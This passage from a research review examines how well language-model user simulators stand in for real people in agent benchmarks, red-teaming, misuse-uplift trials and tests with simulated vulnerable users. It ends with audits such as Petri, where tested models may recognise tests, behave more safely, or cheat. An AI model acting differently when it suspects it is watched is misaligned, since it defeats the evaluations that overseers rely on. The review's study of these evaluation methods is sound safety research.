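Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points, although the overall success rates were only about 5 points apart (45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator). The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations at the 0% level, but only 39.0% at the 60% level.

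Part of this error probably arises because the researchers sorted the tasks into levels using the same five runs that supply the simulated success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and will then seem to improve with any new customer, human or simulated. This sorting can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, though that level contains only three tasks.

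The error also depended on who the people were. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White US speakers of Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Black US speakers of African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between US speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, but not between countries. The US result combines all ages and controls for education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people.

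Seshadri and colleagues compared only GPT-4o with people, so their study does not show whether a stronger simulator would be better calibrated. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, GPT-4o already made the agent look too successful, and a simulator that made the agent's job even easier would presumably increase the error. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for these speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

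Simulators can also mislead developers about what to fix. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49%. In 45 failed conversations with people, it was at fault in about 24%, and the person in 62%, often through a misunderstanding or by doing only part of the task.

### Is the most human-like simulator the most useful?

Simulator capability seems to matter for training assistants. In a study by Suh and colleagues, the 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. The researchers also varied the simulator's size and compared each trained assistant with the untrained original on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The win rate is how often language-model judges found that the trained assistant met more checklist items than the original, with ties counted as half.

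| Type of simulator | Model | Trained assistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told to play a user with a given persona | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% |

More capable role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants, but the largest fine-tuned simulator did. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages better, so they became both more humanlike and more useful with size. The smallest fine-tuned simulator was more useful than a role-playing model more than four times its size.

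People judged only two of the assistants in the table, those trained with the simplest role-player and the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator, and only on writing tasks. On WildBench, those two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding. The fine-tuned simulators may have had an advantage on WildBench, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as their training data.

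The most human-like simulator was not the most useful for ranking agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators, one of them from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), on 351 real sessions. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared this with a ranking based on real users' reactions. They also scored how closely the simulators matched users as a group, and how well each simulator kept to an individual user's goal, requirements and manner. The table shows four of the six simulators, with scores out of 100.

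| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Match with users as a group | Match with individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues' design, using GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model than Sonnet 5, gave the best ranking of the nine agents. Its ranking put about six of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the wrong order, compared with about ten for Sonnet 5. The difference is small, and the two simulators had different prompts, so the result doesn't show that smaller models rank agents better. But it does mean that a builder cannot assume the simulator with the most human-like behaviour will give the right ranking.

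MIMESIS, the small model that Phan and colleagues trained to resemble users, did worst at ranking agents. It matched users fairly well as a group but often failed to match the individual user's goal or manner. It also received only the agent's written replies, not the files the agent produced, so it had less chance to detect bad work.

### How simulators react to a bad agent

A useful simulator should respond differently to a bad agent than to a good one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately unhelpful agent, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue badly. Participants' average frustration rating rose from 0.06 with the good agent to 0.16 with the bad one, and their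 satisfaction rating fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

Meshi and colleagues then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. They gave the first only written instructions, which included leaving if it became too annoyed. They showed the second three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and they fine-tuned the third on human conversations. For the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good agent.

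*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that the simulator that had only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the unhelpful agent. A test that used it would make a bad agent look better than it is. The other two simulators became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. Since all three used Gemini models, the improvement probably came from the human conversations rather than greater capability.

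Yet none of the simulators could pass for a person. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A simulator can therefore be easy to recognise and still react to a bad agent in roughly the right way, which matters more for testing. However, the study tested only one kind of bad agent, and it used a language model to judge the simulators' frustration.

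### The case for strong simulators

A simulator that doesn't keep to its task can make a good agent fail. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes how simulators with 7 and 8 billion parameters failed to stick to the user's goal in conversations that included τ-bench tasks. In a test with hospital records, *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that cheaper models often left out a condition or ended the conversation before giving all the necessary details. Jain and Sandhu found that simulators rarely abandoned or changed the goal, but doing so lowered the agent's pass rate by about 52 percentage points on average.

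In their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, a specialised user simulator, sometimes took the wrong role and introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Good simulators make few serious mistakes. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), reviewers found errors that could prevent success in 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, and that a GPT-5.5 agent's score changed little when different models played the user. So the 9-point range in Seshadri and colleagues' study may not apply to every benchmark.

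A newer model doesn't always follow instructions better. In Jain and Sandhu's study, GPT-4.1 mini followed all its instructions in 75% of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini did so in only 60%. Gemma-31B, which anyone can download, did so in 85%, just behind the leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 86%. A clearer prompt can also help. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a simulator broke the rules of the conversation in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the researchers spelled out when it should act and when it should wait.

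The agent in Jain and Sandhu's study also had its highest average score with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the simulator that followed instructions best. A stronger simulator may therefore raise an agent's score by making fewer mistakes, rather than by being too easy a customer. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Choosing a simulator and checking it against people

A builder who wants to find out whether an agent can do a job when the user does their part should choose a simulator that follows instructions reliably. Capability is a rough guide to how reliably a model follows instructions, but reading a sample of its conversations is a better one.

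To find out how an agent will do with customers, information about real users is more valuable than a stronger model. Dou and colleagues gave simulators detailed profiles drawn from 909 human conversations. In maths tutoring, this raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77, and in writing documents from 0.55 to 0.70. When they gave the profiles to five different models, the leading ones were within about 0.04 of each other. (The profiles came from the same conversations that they used for the comparison, so the gain might be smaller with new users.)

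Using several simulators guards against the quirks of one model. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle people's emotions, each of the two simulators gave higher scores to the model it was built on. But simulators from different developers can be similarly patient and polite, so researchers still need to check results with people even when the simulators agree.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and that builders report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. The set can't be very small, because a builder needs about 300 human conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 54% and 65% in the example above. Dou and colleagues report a cost of $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation, so comparing two agents would cost between $3,000 and $4,000.

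The participants should include the groups who will use the agent, and some should talk to a deliberately bad agent. The builder should also ask participants whether the agent solved their problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful, and they rated a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

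Paid participants are usually instructed to finish the task, so their behavior is a poor guide to when impatient customers give up. A builder who wants to learn this needs records of people who were free to leave.

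## Should the pattern be expected in red-teaming?

The answer depends on the simulated user's role. The simulator can play an attacker looking for the system's worst failure, an ordinary or ill-informed person whose likely behaviour the developer wants to estimate, or a vulnerable person, such as someone with depression. An attacker doesn't need to be humanlike, so a more capable one should be more useful. In the other two roles, unrealistic behaviour makes estimates of the risk less accurate, but there is little evidence that simulators become steadily less realistic as they grow more capable.

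### Finding the worst failure

A chatbot's developer wants to know if anyone can make it give dangerous advice, however unusual that person is. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts before giving up | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
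| 500 | 99.3% |

The last row is most relevant for developers worried about determined attackers, because real attackers can also automate their attempts. Rows nearer the top are more useful for estimating how often curious users will get through. Satisficing matters for that estimate because the number who get through depends on how soon people settle for a refusal. No study appears to have compared how soon simulated and real users give up after being refused.

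Automation seems to help attackers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 practice challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people working by hand were often about five times as fast on some creative problems. Only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled. The researchers work for Dreadnode, a vendor in this field. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that such comparisons are difficult because human attackers range from experts to beginners and programs often make far more attempts.

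An attacker's success depends on its instructions as well as its ability. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated red-teaming works and found that the instructions used in them varied widely. They then had one model attack five others 22,500 times, using 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined it. Naming the risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it with moderate precision. One red team may therefore find more failures than another without having a stronger attacker.

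A capable model may also refuse to play an attacker, because post-training teaches models to avoid causing harm. If newer models refuse more often, they could become less useful as attackers. But satisficing would not be the reason, and a developer could avoid the refusals by using a version without that training.

### Estimating what ordinary people would do

Many security failures happen because someone ignores a warning or reveals too much. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators reproduce this behaviour. Its 30 tests are based on 15 studies of people. Four cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk. The simulated participants matched the original ones in age, sex, education and income where those details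 were available.

Twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100 when they received only demographic details. The figures for the two Nano models come from the group averages that Li and colleagues report.

| Family | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Nano 59.8, Mini 61.0, full model 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | Nano 60.8, full model 60.0, full model with more reasoning 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite 63.6, Flash 58.5 |

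Li and colleagues conclude that bigger, newer and smarter models are often no better and sometimes worse. They suggest capable models may be too rational to imitate people's security decisions. But the gap between OpenAI's small and large models comes mostly from GPT-4.1. Without it, the large models average 59.5 and the small ones 60.3.

GPT-4.1's low score also depends on the prompt. When Li and colleagues added a description of the person's attitudes toward the situation being tested, GPT-4.1 gained 7.4 points and GPT-4.1 Mini lost 6.6, which put the larger model ahead. Extra reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by one point, which is weak evidence that the reasoning did harm.

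The behaviour scores need particular care. Most of these tests compare how common a behaviour is under two conditions, for example whether people disclose more on a casual website than on a formal one. If r is the ratio of the two rates, and is at least 1, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

with a maximum of 100. A simulator that doesn't react to the difference at all scores 50, so the average behaviour score of 56 is not much of an achievement. The formula also leaves out the size of the human effect. A simulator that reacts far more strongly than people do therefore scores higher than one that matches them.

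Li and colleagues' examples better indicate the direction of the error. Simulated users often applied security rules too broadly or behaved in an idealised way. In one of the original experiments, people revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over what would be published, but some simulators revealed less. Simulated users this cautious would be hard to deceive, so a product tested on them would look safer than it is.

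Li and colleagues also tried a prompt based partly on Simon's bounded rationality. In it, they asked four models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as people do in everyday life. Overall scores rose by 2.1 to 3.2 points. Scores for behaviour and relationships improved by about 3 points each, while those for attitudes fell by 1.9.

The fall plausibly happened because real people tend to express higher standards in surveys than they follow in practice, while the new prompt made simulated people report more compromise. When asked how motivated they were to keep their accounts safe, one simulated person answered 5 out of 5 with the ordinary prompt but 3 with the new one, because they now balanced security against convenience.

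This prompt does not test satisficing, because it sets no aspiration level and involves no search. Weighing costs against benefits is closer to Stigler's account than to Simon's.

### Novices who might misuse a model

Developers also want to know how much a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure "uplift", or how much better people perform with the model. Automated tests are easy to repeat but do not capture the back-and-forth of real misuse well. Human trials capture it well but are slow and expensive, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests using their results to build benchmarks that can be simulated.

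A strong model playing a novice would probably perform too well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours. Access to language models helped them substantially, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices therefore didn't get all the help they could have from the models, and a simulated novice might not make the same mistakes.

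*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models seemed to help novices start tasks and get further through them, even when it did not help more of them finish. Some participants hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens with them. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people.

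An overly capable simulator would not necessarily overstate uplift, because it might also do too well without help. These invented figures show the problem.

| | Real novices | Simulated novices |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed without the model | 10% | 60% |
| Succeed with the model | 30% | 70% |
| Uplift | 20 points | 10 points |

The simulation overstates how often novices succeed but halves the model's apparent uplift. A developer who looked only at uplift would therefore underestimate the danger of releasing the model.

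No study appears to have compared simulated novices with real ones. The nearest evidence comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which human experts and language models playing experts estimated how much AI would increase the risk in a ransomware scenario. The human estimates were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows the true increase, so the human estimates may be the wrong ones.

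Satisficing could matter in red-teaming because novices may stop asking questions once an answer seems good enough, even if it is wrong or incomplete. A simulator that kept checking would succeed more often than real novices do.

### Playing a vulnerable person

Simulated patients tend to be too articulate and to recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with depression to people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations. The human messages averaged 18 words, while the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were describing their problems with little reflection. The simulated patients mostly moved on by about the third turn and soon sounded more positive. A chatbot tested on such patients would seem to help more than it does.

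Hoang and colleagues also report that larger models are not reliably more realistic. The models' overall scores, where higher means closer to the human conversations, depend on which of two methods the researchers used to set up the patient.

| Models compared | Patient-Ψ: smaller, larger | Roleplay-doh: smaller, larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 61.8, 55.6 | 52.1, 55.7 |
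| Qwen, 30 and 72 billion | 59.7, 57.3 | 47.8, 51.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | 49.2, 46.6 | 38.7, 33.3 |

The smaller model scores better in every comparison under Patient-Ψ, but in only one under Roleplay-doh. The Llama and Qwen pairs also compare models from different generations. Only gpt-oss gets worse with size under both methods, mainly because the larger version uses a more varied vocabulary than patients do. Without the vocabulary measure, the larger version would be about two points ahead of the smaller one under Patient-Ψ and half a point behind under Roleplay-doh.

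Simulated patients can also seem less ill than their designers intended. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians to judge simulated users whose prompts specified a level of suicide risk. The clinicians' ratings differed from that level in 59 of 208 cases and were lower in 53 of those. The users' openness about their risk matched the prompt only 36.5% of the time. A test meant to cover people in immediate danger, or people who only hint at it, may therefore include fewer of them than its designers think.

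#### Persistence and the measured risk

Some simulators push harder than a typical user would, which can make a chatbot look more dangerous. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed more often when the simulated teenager kept pressing after a refusal. Without a prompt telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and 11.8 for mental health diagnosis.

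Suppose a chatbot fails 40% of the time when teenagers accept its limits and 52% when they push back. If a quarter of real teenagers push back, the overall failure rate is 43%, but a simulator that always pushes back would give 52%. The study does not measure how many real teenagers push back, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were realistic.

The study's overall failure rate of 43.3% is also closer to a worst case than to an average, because a chatbot was counted as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, however the teenager behaved. In the comparisons between accepting and declining outside help, failure rates were only 19.9% and 23.7%.

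*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with a simulator that played people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment. The simulator was instructed to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure. Across 810 conversations, worrying chatbot behaviour was widespread and increased as conversations went on. Clinicians found the exchanges fairly realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average.

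Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor". That is reasonable if it means that real users could encounter at least these kinds of harm. But because the simulator was looking for failures, the results can't serve as a minimum for how often real patients would encounter those harms.

The simulator also satisficed, in a sense, because it ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed. It could miss a more serious failure a few turns later. Someone looking for the worst case would need to continue past the first failure.

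When risk increases over a conversation, a simulator that stays longer than a real person would makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is, and one that leaves too early makes it look safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations lasted at most ten turns, and *SIM-UT* notes that real conversations with medical chatbots are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

#### Checking realism

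Developers can base their simulated users on real cases. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) draws on 40 published sources about people whose delusions began or worsened while they were using chatbots. These cases make the simulated stories more plausible, but they are not a representative sample of vulnerable users, because people mostly write about conversations that went badly.

Clinicians' ratings are an imperfect check of realism. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that realism has no agreed standard, and that the therapy sessions clinicians know best are unlike chats with a machine. A simulated patient could also seem realistic because it fits a stereotype. *SimAI* (2026) leaves open whether safety findings from simulated vulnerable users carry over to expert role-play or to real use.

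### When the tested model recognises a test

Unrealistic users may also lead the tested model to recognise that it is in a test and behave more safely than it would with real users. This can affect even a search for the worst failure, where it would otherwise not matter how human the simulated user seems.

Anthropic audits its models with a tool called Petri. One model, the auditor, plays the user and sets up the situation, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The system cards, or safety reports, for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also raise the problem of models recognising tests.

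Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues that a test needs, such as giving the model unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as a user who behaves implausibly. To remove avoidable clues, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a new version if one seems unrealistic. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, with a median fall of 47.3%. With the classifier alone, the fall was 37.2%.

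Yet most models misbehaved about as often as before. Recognising the test may not have changed their behaviour much, or they may still have recognised it without saying so. The changes also led several models to take less unrequested action, probably because the more realistic scenarios made opportunities for misbehaviour easier to miss.

In another Anthropic study, auditors received real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models' cheating rate did not change significantly.

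People's judgements may not show whether a model would notice that a user is simulated. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators who read 64 real and simulated sessions could not reliably tell them apart (51.6% accuracy). But the researchers had matched the sessions' length and formatting, which removed clues that a tested model might use. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who also used Petri, found no chatbot that recognised the audit, though one could have recognised it without saying so.

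No study appears to have measured whether more capable simulators are easier or harder to recognise. A stronger model might invent a more plausible situation but still write like an assistant. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes using base models to write user prompts that were hard to distinguish from real ones. The audits became only slightly more realistic, because the harmful scenarios and unnatural conversation structure still made them recognisable as tests.
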